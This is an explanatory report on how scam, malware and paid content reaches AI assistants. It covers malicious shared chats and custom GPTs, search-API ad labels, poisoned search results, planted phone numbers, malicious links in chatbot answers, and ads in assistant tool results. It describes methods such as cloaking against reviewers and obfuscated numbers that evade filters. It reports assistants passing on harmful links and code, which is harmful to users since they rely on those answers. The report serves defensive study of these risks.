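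*Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents involving this Google Sites address, but confirmed in only two of them that the victim had come through a custom GPT. The other victims may have arrived by other routes, or their computers may have kept no record of the route, so the 40 incidents cannot all be attributed to the custom GPT. Tom's Guide's *Security researchers discover fake ChatGPT ads that trick you into downloading malware* reports that a second company, Island, also found sponsored Google ads that took Windows users to custom GPTs.

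### What the companies removed and what came back

OpenAI removed the first "Plus 5.6" on September 25, and researchers found a second two days later. When Zorz checked the second one at the end of the month, it was still online but no longer pointed to the lure. Anthropic took down the July artifact, but Huntress kept seeing infections through August from the outside website that had supplied the malware. After Trend Micro's report on the shared chats, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the conversations and said it was adding further protections to the sharing feature.

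OpenAI is also phasing out custom GPTs. Users of personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create or publish them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, though many can still edit the ones they have. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* sets December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected business customers. OpenAI presents this as a move to plugins and doesn't connect it with malware. Retiring custom GPTs will close one route but won't affect shared conversations.

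Google and the AI companies could each do more with information they already have. Trend Micro recommends that Google apply stricter verification to ads that lead to shared AI conversations. Google could probably refuse most of these ads without affecting many honest advertisers, since few would need one. Trend Micro also suggests that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid ads. Anthropic should be able to recognise those visitors because the address their browser requests includes Google's campaign number.

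### The host and the author

A domain name identifies the organisation that controls a website, but it identifies a page's author only if that organisation writes everything on the site. OpenAI's real download page is at chatgpt.com/download, and the fake outage notice was at an address that began with chatgpt.com/s/. Someone who checked only the domain would have approved both, and a company that blocked the domain would have cut its staff off from ChatGPT.

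Criminals exploited this gap long before people could share chatbot conversations. Kaspersky lists malicious documents on Dropbox, phishing in Google Docs and malware in comments on GitHub. Most people who open a Google Doc probably don't assume Google wrote it. A shared ChatGPT conversation is easier to misread, because ChatGPT may have written the text, in its usual format and tone. A reader who has had good advice from ChatGPT has some reason to trust it again, and may not consider that a stranger decided what this answer would contain.

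The pages carried signs of their origin. ChatGPT's shared conversations had the line "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". Anthropic labels every published artifact "Content is user-generated and unverified." The fake outage notice appeared below two buttons, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", that a real notice would not have. Some visitors must have missed or misunderstood these signs, but nobody has published a count of those who noticed and left, so how well such labels work is unknown.

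A visitor could also check the rest of the address, since "/share/" after the domain marks a user's conversation on both ChatGPT and Claude. But the visitor would have to know this, and Google's ads may hide that part of the address. In the Atlas case, the ad showed that the page was on chatgpt.com but not its full address. People looking for ChatGPT, Claude or Atlas could still have avoided the malicious pages by opening the vendor's home page instead of searching. That would not have helped people who wanted to clear disk space or fix a Mac's sound, because they were looking for advice rather than a particular vendor's download.

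### Whether an assistant would judge such a page better

A person picked the search result in each of these cases, so the cases don't show what an assistant would do with the same page.

An assistant would have some advantages. It can read the full address, and it can often decode a disguised command and see that the command downloads software from an unrelated website. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the instructions in the fake Atlas guide, ChatGPT answered that doing so wasn't safe. Nagar and colleagues tried to recreate the sound-repair conversation using the prompt that ChatGPT gave them as the original, and got a safety message instead of a harmful command.

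Neither test closely resembles the situation that matters, in which a user simply asks how to install Atlas and the assistant has to judge instructions it finds on a website. Kaspersky's question already expressed suspicion, and Nagar and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would write dangerous instructions itself. Both were isolated trials, so they don't give a rate of success or failure.

An assistant might still fail to recognise these pages as malicious. A model that has learned to prefer official websites may trust a page more because it is on chatgpt.com. The software that extracts a page's main text may drop the line about an anonymous user but keep the instructions. With "Plus 5.6", the lure appeared only after someone typed a message, so an assistant that only fetched the page would not have seen it. Cloaking could also have misled an assistant that followed the button on the fake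 outage notice, as it misled URLScan.

It is also unclear how often an assistant would encounter these pages, since none of these investigations measured how often the search services behind assistants return shared chats. Huntress notes that shared Claude links can appear in search results once somebody posts them on a site that search engines crawl, such as a forum, so an attacker might not need an ad to reach an assistant.

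To measure how far a trusted domain misleads a search agent, researchers could ask the agent how to free disk space on a Mac and place the same malicious guide among its results, under chatgpt.com in half of the trials and under an unknown domain in the other half. They could then compare how often the agent passed on the guide's command in each group. Repeating the trials without the "anonymous" line would show whether that line helps.

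## How promoted and spam pages enter an assistant's search results

Search results reach assistants through several channels. Some developers buy the results as data from suppliers. ChatGPT and Claude have search built in, and browser agents open a results page and read it much as a person would. The channel affects whether an attacker's ad reaches the assistant and whether it is still labeled as an ad.

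### Search APIs

A search API lets a program send a query and receive the results as structured data, with a named field for each title, address and description. Several companies sell APIs that load Google's results page and convert it into this form. According to their documentation, these APIs label paid results as paid, but the label and the way a developer can lose it differ between companies.

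cloro's *Sponsored ads* describes a list called "ads" that comes with every Google search, with no need to ask for it. The organic results are in a different list. The ad label is therefore the name of the list, and a developer who merged the two lists before handing them to a model would delete it. A developer who passed on only the organic list would remove the ads altogether. The sample program on cloro's product page prints just the organic list, so someone who copied it would keep ads away from the model without ever having decided to.

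XCrawl lists "sponsored" as a field for each result, next to the title, address and description. Merging result lists can't remove this label, but a developer who wanted to save context space might keep only the title, address and description. The ad would then look like any other result.

A Google scraper sold on the platform Apify offers paid results as an optional extra. In *Add-on*, the user jeannekim52 complained that the option wasn't working. A single complaint doesn't establish a general fault, but it illustrates that an empty list of ads can mean either that Google showed none or that the software failed to recognise them. Oxylabs' *Ads Max* describes a service that limits each page to ten results to get as many ads as possible. The service's customers presumably monitor advertising, and the developer of an assistant would have little reason to choose it.

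An API may also miss the ads that matter most. cloro's sample request specifies a country and a device type, so a search run as a Windows user in the United States would probably not show an ad aimed at Mac users in Taiwan.

Google's official search API no longer accepts new customers and will shut down on January 1, 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API*. Octoparse, which sells a competing product, says the API never returned the full results page with its ads. Developers who replace it with a service that copies the whole page will have ads in their data, perhaps for the first time, and will have to decide what to do with them.

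### Search built into assistants

In ChatGPT and Claude, it is harder to tell what the search provider sends to the model. Users see the answer and its citations but not the raw results, so they can't check whether those results included ads or whether the ads were labeled.

An experiment could test whether ads reach a particular assistant through its search results. A researcher could invent a program, put an unusual phrase on its web page, ask search engines not to index the page, and buy ads for the program's name. If the assistant then repeated the phrase, it had almost certainly reached the page through the ad. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that ads don't reach it, since the provider might have received the ad and the model might not have used it.

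Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, shows ads in its finished answers. DataForSEO's *Paid Ads in AI Mode SERP API* (2026) announced in July that the company's API would return these ads as a separate paid item, together with the text that introduces them. cloro also puts the ads in their own section, and says they appear when a prompt suggests that the user wants to buy something. Both keep the ads labeled, but an ad's place in the answer doesn't show whether the model received it as input when generating the rest.

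### Browser agents

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser for the user by loading pages, reading them and clicking links. When it searches Google, it loads the whole results page, including the ads and the "Sponsored results" heading above them.

Whether the heading reaches the model depends on how the agent reads the page. If the agent works from screenshots, the heading should appear even in one taken partway through the ads, because Google says it stays visible as people scroll. Other agents work from the page's text or from a list of its links. In plain text, a single heading covers up to four ads, and the model has to work out where the group ends. A list of links may omit the heading because it isn't a link. An attacker's copy of the Quillpack site could then be first in the list and the genuine site fifth, with only their addresses to distinguish them.

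An agent that runs on the user's own computer shares the user's location and device type, so it may also receive ads that attackers target at people like the user. If it controls the ordinary browser on a Mac, it might also pass the cloaking tests that Microsoft described in August, which a search provider's crawler would probably fail. A browser agent is therefore more likely than other kinds of assistant to encounter both a malicious ad and the harmful page behind it.

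### Paid pages without an ad label

Google's ad label covers only the positions that Google sells. A company can also pay a website to publish an article about its product, offer commissions through affiliate links (links that pay the publisher when a reader buys or signs up), or pay a distribution service to send a press release to news sites. If the resulting page ranks well, a search API correctly lists it as an organic result, because the company paid for the content and not for the position.

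Suppose a competitor of Quillpack pays websites $20 for each customer they send. One of these websites publishes a list of the ten best document converters, with the competitor first and Quillpack, which is free and pays no referral fees, ninth. The publisher may sincerely prefer the competitor, but readers ought to know about the $20. The page may disclose it in a line at the top or bottom, but a short search excerpt probably won't include that line, and software that extracts the main text may remove it along with the menus. Google also asks publishers to mark paid links as "sponsored" in the page's code, but that code usually disappears when software converts the page to plain text. The model would then receive the ranking without any notice that the competitor pays the publisher.

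Press releases can make one company's claim look like several independent reports. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape issued a release about scam phone numbers in AI answers. The distribution service Business Wire carried it, and the same text appeared on the websites of a local newspaper (Mammoth Times, 2025) and a radio station (AM 920 The Answer, *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*). An assistant that retrieved all three copies could cite them as separate sources for a finding that came only from Aurascape.

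A press release can also read like journalism. ESET's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) appeared on a New Zealand news site, with one line near the top naming ESET as the source. The rest refers to ESET in the third person and quotes its country manager at length, so an excerpt from the middle would not show that the company wrote it.

Aurascape and ESET made their claims under their own names, and both have products to sell. A criminal could use the same channels to recommend a lookalike site, which would get the site mentioned on a domain that an assistant might trust. The mention would be a paid promotion without an ad label to alert the assistant.

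### One page and an obscure question

Investigators have documented several cases in which an assistant showed the user a false or harmful source. None of the original accounts describes a paid placement.

In February 2026 a BBC journalist spent 20 minutes writing a joke page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that doesn't exist. According to his account, quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, though Claude was not. Despite the article's title, the assistants more likely found the page by searching than through training, because a day is very little time to retrain and release a model.

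The journalist had picked a question that nobody else had written about, so his page had no real competition. New software can create the same opportunity, because people start searching for its name before many reliable pages about it exist.

### The fake OpenClaw installer in Bing

OpenClaw was a new name of this kind. Its makers released the agent as Clawdbot in November 2025, renamed it Moltbot in late January 2026, and changed the name to OpenClaw three days later. Days after that, on February 2, attackers published a fake OpenClaw installer for Windows on GitHub, a site that hosts most open-source projects' code.

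Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* reconstructs one infection. A user searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows", and the top suggestion in Bing's AI results linked directly to the attackers' GitHub repository. The user downloaded the installer and ran it. Huntress received an alert on February 9 and reported the repository, which had been online for about eight days when GitHub removed it within eight hours.

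The repository would have passed a superficial check. It belonged to a GitHub organisation called "openclaw-installer", which looks more official than a personal account. The attackers filled it with code from a genuine project by Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company. But GitHub lets a project's owner offer finished programs for download, which don't have to match the displayed code. A person or a model that reviewed only the code would have found nothing wrong.

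The downloaded program installed several infostealers and GhostSocks, which routes criminals' traffic through the victim's computer. A criminal with the victim's stolen password can then appear to log in from the victim's own connection. Malwarebytes' *Beware of fake OpenClaw installers, even if Bing points you to GitHub* (2026) adds that this routing can draw victims into abuse investigations, because other people's attacks seem to come from their IP address. Mac users got a one-line command that installed Atomic Stealer.

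Huntress argues that an experienced person would have recognised the page as fake, because the Mac command fetched its file from a second, unrelated GitHub organisation. The victim was a technical user, according to IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack*, but someone installing the Windows version had no reason to read the Mac command. Bing's system had access to the same sign but either didn't check for it or gave it too little weight.

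Why Bing ranked the page so high is less certain. Huntress concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough, but it did not test this, for example by comparing similar pages on other websites. The attackers may also have promoted the page. In January, the same GitHub account had advertised a different repository in the discussion area of the real OpenClaw project, whose members closed the post as spam.

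Huntress's evidence indicates that Bing's AI recommended an unpaid page and that a person ran the program. Nothing in the report suggests that the attackers bought an ad. TechRadar's *Hackers exploit OpenClaw to spread malware via GitHub* cites Huntress for the details but describes "a malvertising campaign on Bing", so a reader who relied on it would count this as evidence that paid placement can steer an assistant.

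Huntress found that another account had created a near copy of the repository a day after the removal. Attackers had also published a fake installer for ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, as early as December.

### Microsoft's lookalike download sites

Another campaign copied the download sites of free programs that PC enthusiasts use, including the hardware monitor HWMonitor, the disk checker CrystalDiskInfo and the graphics test FurMark. Microsoft has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026. The attackers chose these programs because their users tend to own powerful graphics cards, which can mine cryptocurrency.

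A visitor to one of these sites downloaded an archive that contained the genuine program and a malicious file. When the visitor opened the program, it loaded the malicious file. That file silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support tool, and connected it to the attackers' server. The attackers could then install mining software, or later steal data. Because the genuine program opened normally, the victim had little reason to suspect the website, or an assistant that had recommended it.

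The attackers relied mainly on SEO poisoning, but in April Microsoft also saw reports that people who asked chatbots where to download software had received links to the attackers' domains. Microsoft shows one such answer. It also found records on VirusTotal, a service that scans files and web addresses, with traffic data that included chatbots as a possible source of visits to the malicious domains.

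Microsoft says this finding rests on "observed patterns and correlated data sources" and that the example answer doesn't indicate a systemic problem with any particular AI service. A web address can carry a tag naming the site a visitor came from, but the tag stays in place if someone copies the address and sends it to a colleague or a scanner, so a tagged visit may not have come directly from that site. There is good evidence that at least one assistant gave out a link to these sites, but Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 150 domains appeared in chatbot answers or how many infections started there.

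It is also unclear whether the attackers did anything specifically to reach chatbots, because an assistant that relies on a search engine can pick up pages that attackers promoted for human searchers. OECD's *AI Chatbot Recommendations Abused to Spread Cryptojacking Malware*, a machine-written entry in an incident database, goes well beyond what Microsoft established. It states as fact that criminals "manipulated AI chatbot responses" and that the chatbots' role was pivotal to the harm.

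Microsoft does not mention any ads in this campaign. Some victims picked the sites themselves from unpaid search results, while others followed links that a chatbot had picked for them.

### Code from a scam page

An assistant can also use a harmful source without sending the user to it. In 2024 a developer reported losing about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after using code that ChatGPT supplied for a trading bot. The code, which drew on a scam page, sent the private key that controlled the money in the developer's wallet to a fraudulent website posing as a programming service.

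The dangerous address was inside the code, so the developer didn't have to click on a search result or visit a lookalike site. Anyone who runs such a program without reading it gets no chance to judge the source. There is no evidence that the scammers paid for placement. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT found the page by searching or had learned its contents during training. This affects the remedy, because a search provider can stop returning a page as soon as someone reports it, but can't remove what a model has already learned.

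The security company Netcraft warned in 2025 that attackers were designing pages to rank well with chatbots. Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* reports that such pages may offer correct documentation or pose as support sites. Correct documentation makes the attack harder to detect because the attacker needs to change only one address or command, and a model can check the rest of the page against other sources and find that they agree.

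### Planted phone numbers

In September 2026, a different kind of fraud involved fake customer-service numbers in assistants' answers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports a study by three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz. They found that scammers were planting the numbers where ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews would pick them up. Someone who asked how to cancel a flight could get the number of a call centre that offered to help and charged far more than the airline.

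Scammers published thousands of new posts each day on government and university websites and on social media. They put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers, so the numbers got past filters but a language model could still read them. Deleting a post didn't always help, because assistants could still use archived copies.

The researchers detected scammers' attacks on 374 brands, including major airlines and banks. Globes doesn't report how often an assistant repeated a fake number, so the brand count measures the attackers' effort better than their success. Globes also doesn't mention ads. The scammers put their text on other organisations' websites and relied on ordinary retrieval.

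The method was at least nine months old by then. Aurascape's December 2025 release described scammers who uploaded documents to hacked government and university sites and filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and fake phone numbers. They wrote in short questions and answers, which a model can easily quote. According to Gizmodo, Aurascape ran tests in which Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave a scam number for the airline Emirates, and Google's AI Overviews also gave fake numbers.

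ZeroFox, another security company, had also found fake numbers on trusted sites and calls the method classic SEO poisoning. It says Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot score sources partly by domain and treat .gov and .edu addresses as more reliable. If so, the scammers exploited a rule that usually makes sense but fails when a stranger uploads the document, much as the attackers did with shared chats on chatgpt.com and claude.ai.

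Lasker and his colleagues reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its program for rewarding people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Answers do vary, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of what other users will get, but a tester can still measure how often bad answers occur by asking many questions.

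### How often bad links appear

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a June 2026 test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers, such as how to reach an account online. The assistants' 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Netcraft classed about 58 of the links (0.28%) as malicious and found at least one in about 49 of the answers (1.7%).

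The second percentage is larger because each answer had about seven links and counted if even one was bad. Neither figure measures the chance that a user would be harmed. A malicious link listed after six genuine ones is less dangerous than one listed first, like the link Netcraft found in a Copilot answer that led to a phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo.

Netcraft's 2025 research found that 34% of the websites in chatbots' answers were outside the control of the brand in question. That figure and the 1.7% from 2026 measure different problems, so they don't show an improvement. The 2025 test used assistants that didn't browse the web, and it mostly turned up addresses that the models had invented and that an attacker could have bought because nobody had yet registered them. In 2026, the assistants were retrieving pages that attackers already controlled.

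Netcraft attributes the new results to generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will select and quote them. The test shows that malicious pages reached the answers, but it doesn't show why, since ordinary SEO poisoning could have had the same effect. Netcraft has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells services that find and remove fake sites.

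The questions were about login pages, so the rate for software downloads could be higher or lower. Large banks attract many imitators, but they have well-known websites that should rank first in search results. A small program such as Quillpack may have fewer imitators and a much less well-known site.

In a September release, ESET reported that it had looked for dangerous content in ChatGPT's output over 30 days and found links to fake shops, imitation login pages and harmful scripts. ESET describes such results as routine but gives no number of answers or links, so the release can't be used to estimate how common they are. ESET also included links to "potentially unwanted" applications, some of which are annoying rather than criminal. The scripts included some that ChatGPT had written itself as well as those it had found elsewhere.

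In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers, according to TechSpot's *PSA*. The company Podqi followed with a larger test in November, summarised in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Podqi asked assistants questions about roughly 151 brands, such as where to buy them and which regional websites they have. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

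These rates are higher than Netcraft's partly because Podqi defined risky sites more broadly, including shops that sold knockoffs as well as those that impersonated a retailer or revived a defunct one. Podqi also asked about smaller brands, while Netcraft asked about some of the largest banks and retailers.

Podqi found that 57% of the answers that included a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, at 24%. Small brands were the most likely to lose their place to a scam site, and questions about a brand's regional website were among the most likely to produce one. If the brand has no such website, an impostor's page could be the only one that seems to answer the question.

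## Advertising inside assistants and the tools they call

Companies can also buy ads inside an assistant. The assistant's operator may show an ad beside the answer, where the model that writes the answer doesn't have to read it. This works much like an ad on a search page, because it does harm only if a person clicks it. The ad may instead be in the text that the model reads, such as results from a shopping tool. It can then change what the assistant recommends or does, and the user may never see it.

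Assistants have carried ads since 2023, and the companies that sell the ads publish their rules. Much less was known about ads in the tools that assistants call until November 2026, when *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) searched for ads on more than 100,000 servers that provide tools to AI agents.

### The malicious ad in Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in February 2023 and soon began showing ads in it. That September, Malwarebytes researchers asked it where to download Advanced IP Scanner, a program for network administrators (*Malicious ad served inside Bing's AI chatbot*, 2023). When they moved the cursor over the first sentence of the answer, a box opened with an ad that led to a fake copy of the program's website and, below it, a link to the real site. The ad had a small "Ad" label, which Malwarebytes thought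 people could easily miss.

The attackers used cloaking. The ad linked to a site that checked each visitor's IP address, time zone and graphics rendering (which can reveal a virtual machine), then sent suspected bots and researchers to a decoy and everyone else to a lookalike site with a slightly misspelled address. The installer there contained a disguised script that contacted an outside server, presumably to fetch more malware. The attackers had broken into the ad account of a real Australian business and used it for a second ad aimed at lawyers who wanted the case-management program MyCase.

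Bing Chat showed some of the same ads as Bing's ordinary results, so the attackers may not have been targeting an assistant's users. The assistant also had the right website, since the vendor's link was in the box. Nothing in Malwarebytes' account suggests that the model read the ad or preferred it. The harmful link was a paid placement, and a person had to choose it. Malwarebytes doesn't report how many people did.

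The conversation gave the attackers one advantage that a search page would not, because their ad opened from a sentence in the assistant's answer, where a reader would expect to find that sentence's source.

### Which assistants carry ads

The table shows the main assistants' positions on advertising. The rows for AI Overviews, Meta AI, Perplexity and Claude come from *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), which compares official documents as of May 2026.

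| Assistant | Ads | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On the Free and Go plans, where OpenAI has launched ads | Below the answer, with a label |
| Microsoft Copilot | For some users | Below the answer, after a short machine-written introduction |
| Google AI Overviews | Yes, from advertisers' existing Google campaigns | Above or below the overview, and in some countries inside it |
| Google AI Mode | In the US, with ten more countries announced in October | Alongside the answer, with a label |
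| Gemini app | Not yet, but Google is hiring someone to develop them | |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed, but chats can influence the ads people see in Meta's other apps | |
| Perplexity | Product listings, which advertisers can't pay to enter | |
| Claude | None, and Anthropic has promised to keep it that way | |

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. In August, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported their expansion to Europe. OpenAI doesn't show ads to people on its more expensive plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large analysis of who sees the ads. Pouryousef and colleagues report that an audit by Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and a colleague confirmed that ChatGPT shows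 ads below the response, separate from the generated text.

Copilot's ads are harder to find. Schwartz (2026) published a user's screenshot of one in *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*, but couldn't get an ad to appear in a dozen or so attempts of his own. A marketing agency wrote in the Miami Herald that the ads are labeled "Microsoft Advertising" and "Sponsored".

*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is adding ads to follow-up questions in the United States, so an ad can appear well into a conversation. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers a count of ads in Google's AI answers and ChatGPT across five shopping categories, but the count doesn't measure how often a question about installing software brings up an ad.

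Google had twice said it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Schwartz. In December, however, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to develop them. The listing describes using several messages from a chat to choose an ad. Google later made the job title less explicit but didn't change the description.

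Anthropic has promised that Claude's answers will not appear next to sponsored links, be influenced by advertisers, or include product placements that the user did not ask for. This is the only explicit commitment of its kind in Qiu and Mei's comparison. But it can't keep other companies' ads out of the web pages and tool results that users have Claude consult, because Anthropic doesn't write them.

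### When the model reads a separate ad

An ad that looks separate on the screen may still reach a model. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers. The ad system reads the conversation to choose an ad, but by default ChatGPT can't see that ad.

The one exception is when a user opens a menu on the ad and picks "Ask ChatGPT", which shares the ad with the model. A cautious person might do this to check whether an offer is genuine. The model may detect a problem, but the advertiser's text is now in its context. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's responses about shared ads. That can only mean that they can't pay for a favourable reply, since any useful answer about an ad has to draw on the ad's content.

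Before Copilot shows an ad, it writes a short passage that connects the ad to the conversation. Microsoft's *Transforming audience engagement with generative AI* (2024) calls this feature "ad voice". Microsoft wanted the advertiser's message to seem "more inviting and natural to the conversation". In 2025, Microsoft also argued that the passage clearly separates the ad from the answer.

A model presumably has to read the ad, or a description of it, to write that passage. Microsoft doesn't say whether the same model writes the answer. The passage comes after the answer, so it can't change that answer, but it could affect later ones if it stays in the context. An introduction written by Copilot would also help a malicious ad, much as placement in the answer helped the Bing Chat ad.

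Outsiders could test whether an ad changes an assistant's advice. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, c is the conversation, π is the commercial intervention (such as an ad), and ∅ means no intervention. The "do" notation means that the experimenter sets the condition deliberately instead of merely observing it. If an assistant recommends a rival of Quillpack in 30 of 100 conversations with an ad and in 20 of 100 otherwise identical conversations without one, the influence is 10 percentage points.

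ChatGPT is convenient for this experiment because people on the Free plan can turn ads off in return for lower usage limits and fewer features. A researcher could ask the same questions with ads on and off and compare the recommendations. The test would miss any bias toward advertisers that the company had built into the model for all users, because that bias would affect both sets of answers equally.

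### Rules on software downloads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, allow ads for "digital products" and have no specific rule for software downloads. An ad for a fake copy of Quillpack would still break several general rules, which prohibit impersonating a brand, linking to phishing sites or misspelled imitations of real addresses, using deceptive redirects, and hiding content from reviewers. OpenAI also bans ads that imitate ChatGPT's interface, such as a notice to install a new version.

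The rules work only if the review detects violations. OpenAI reviews most ads with automated systems, including language models, and sends some to human reviewers. It rejects pages that its systems can't evaluate. That should stop a page that appears blank to reviewers, but not one that shows them a convincing decoy. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* warns advertisers that its review crawlers may appear in their visitor statistics as paid traffic. An attacker could therefore submit a harmless ad, study those visits and learn which visitors should get the decoy.

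According to the guide, advertisers target ads by describing the conversations or topics they want in "context hints", and OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. The hints don't guarantee placement in any particular conversation, so an attacker has less control than with a Google keyword. Each ad also displays the advertiser's name. If an attacker used a hijacked account and couldn't change that name, a careful reader might wonder why a nutrition company was offering a coding tool.

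Google's *Other restricted businesses* policy is stricter as written. Only authoritative distribution sites may advertise free desktop software, and they must apply first and name the program in the ad. In November, Cato Networks still found Google ads for Homebrew, which is free, under the names of businesses unrelated to software. The rule's examples are files such as installers and browser extensions, so it may not cover a page that offers only a command to paste, even though the command also installs a program.

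Under Google's separate *Unwanted software* policy, an advertiser who breaks the rules gets a warning at least seven days before any suspension. That is reasonable for an honest company with a badly designed installer, but an attacker who expects to lose the account anyway could keep running ads during that week.

As of 2024, Microsoft's rules required advertisers to identify the software and its source, and to disclose whether the download came from a different domain and how it differed from the official version. These requirements suit honest resellers, since someone who distributes a fake installer will lie about its origin.

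Microsoft's rule on "unmoderated user-generated content" may be more useful. Microsoft's *Disallowed content* lists this material, along with malware and phishing, among the things that advertisers can't promote or can promote only under special conditions. Shared chats and published artifacts seem to fit that description. If Microsoft applied the rule to them, attackers could no longer use Bing ads to send people to malicious pages on claude.ai or chatgpt.com.

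These search-ad rules matter for assistants because Google and Microsoft fill much of the ad space in their AI products from advertisers' existing campaigns, as Qiu and Mei explain. An attacker's ad that passes review for ordinary search may also appear in an AI answer, which is how the malicious ad reached Bing Chat.

### Ads in the text that tools return

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that AI agents use to call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. Some servers run on their operator's computers, and agents reach them at an internet address called an endpoint. Others are packages that users install on their own machines. When an agent calls a tool, such as a flight search, the server's reply goes into the model's context.

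The operator of a server can add paid items to that reply. Suppose an agent searches a software directory for document converters and gets five results, the first a rival of Quillpack marked "Sponsored". The user doesn't see these results directly. The model chooses which converters to mention and whether to disclose that one is a paid placement.

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed 173 ad networks for AI agents and chat apps, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's own. Twenty-seven run their own MCP servers, and 39 offer code or an interface that developers can build into an agent or server. The other 107 work only in chat apps and in the programs people use to run agents. Several have names, such as WaitLine and IdleDev, that suggest they show people ads while an agent is working.

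An ad network would be the easiest route for an attacker, because one purchase could reach the users of many tools. But the researchers found only 10 servers whose descriptions mention one.

### How the researchers looked for ads

Pouryousef and colleagues began in November 2026 by searching for public traces of MCP servers in software registries, website certificate records, 41 MCP server directories, settings files that developers had published on GitHub, and the ad networks' documentation. They found 332,130 endpoints and contacted each one without logging in. Of these, 101,363 replied with a list of what they offered, for a total of nearly 1.2 million tools.

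Calling a tool can have consequences, such as sending a message or charging an advertiser, so the researchers called only tools that appeared to only read data and that didn't handle private information or record ad views and clicks. A language model wrote a query for each tool. The researchers called about 355,000 tools and received usable results from about 214,000, on nearly 80,000 servers. For servers that users install themselves, they read the code of 122,656 packages without running it.

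A keyword search then flagged possible ads. Keywords produce many false alarms, since "ad" can stand for Microsoft's Active Directory and "sponsor" can mean the backer of a clinical trial, so language models checked the flagged servers, or a sample of them where the signs were weak. They counted an item as an ad only if they found evidence of a paid relationship, such as a sponsored label, a recognisable affiliate link or a statement by the operator.

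The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 of the 101,363 endpoints (0.57%). Of these, 495 mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions, 226 returned ads during the test, and 142 did both. More than half of the 579 declared advertising but returned no ads during the test. Only 0.04% of the installable packages served ads.

These figures are a lower bound on advertising through MCP. Almost 160,000 of the endpoints required credentials, so the researchers couldn't see what users of those endpoints receive. They sent the open endpoints a small number of fixed queries, on a few dates and from one location, so they would have missed ads shown only for other questions or in other countries.

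The percentage also counts every server equally, regardless of how many people use it. Users would encounter ads far more often than 0.57% suggests if agents sent one call in ten to ad-serving shopping tools, and less often if the ad-serving servers were mostly abandoned experiments. The study doesn't include usage figures that would show how often users encounter ads.

### Who inserts the ads

On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves. Nearly all of the roughly 50 ad-serving packages also carried their operator's own affiliate identifier, which tells a shop whom to pay. Outside sources, including ad networks, accounted for 4% of the ads on the remote servers. Pouryousef and colleagues could not tell who had inserted another 42%, and they note that an operator's involvement is the easiest to establish. The share from outside sources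 such as ad networks may therefore be higher than 4%.

Most of the operators' ads were unlabeled affiliate links. An operator can replace each shop link in ordinary search results with one that earns a commission, and the agent may still receive the same products in the same order. But a sponsored item is one the operator adds to the results, so it can change what the agent gets to compare. The researchers found sponsored items on only nine servers.

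An attacker would find it hard to exploit a link to a well-known shop, because the operator chose that shop. They could instead offer operators a commission on downloads of a malicious program, or buy a sponsored placement from an ad network. Three of the packages in the study, all from one developer, displayed sponsored cards from the Lulu ad network. A user who checked only the developer's own code would not know which ads the network would supply later.

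### How the ads change with the query

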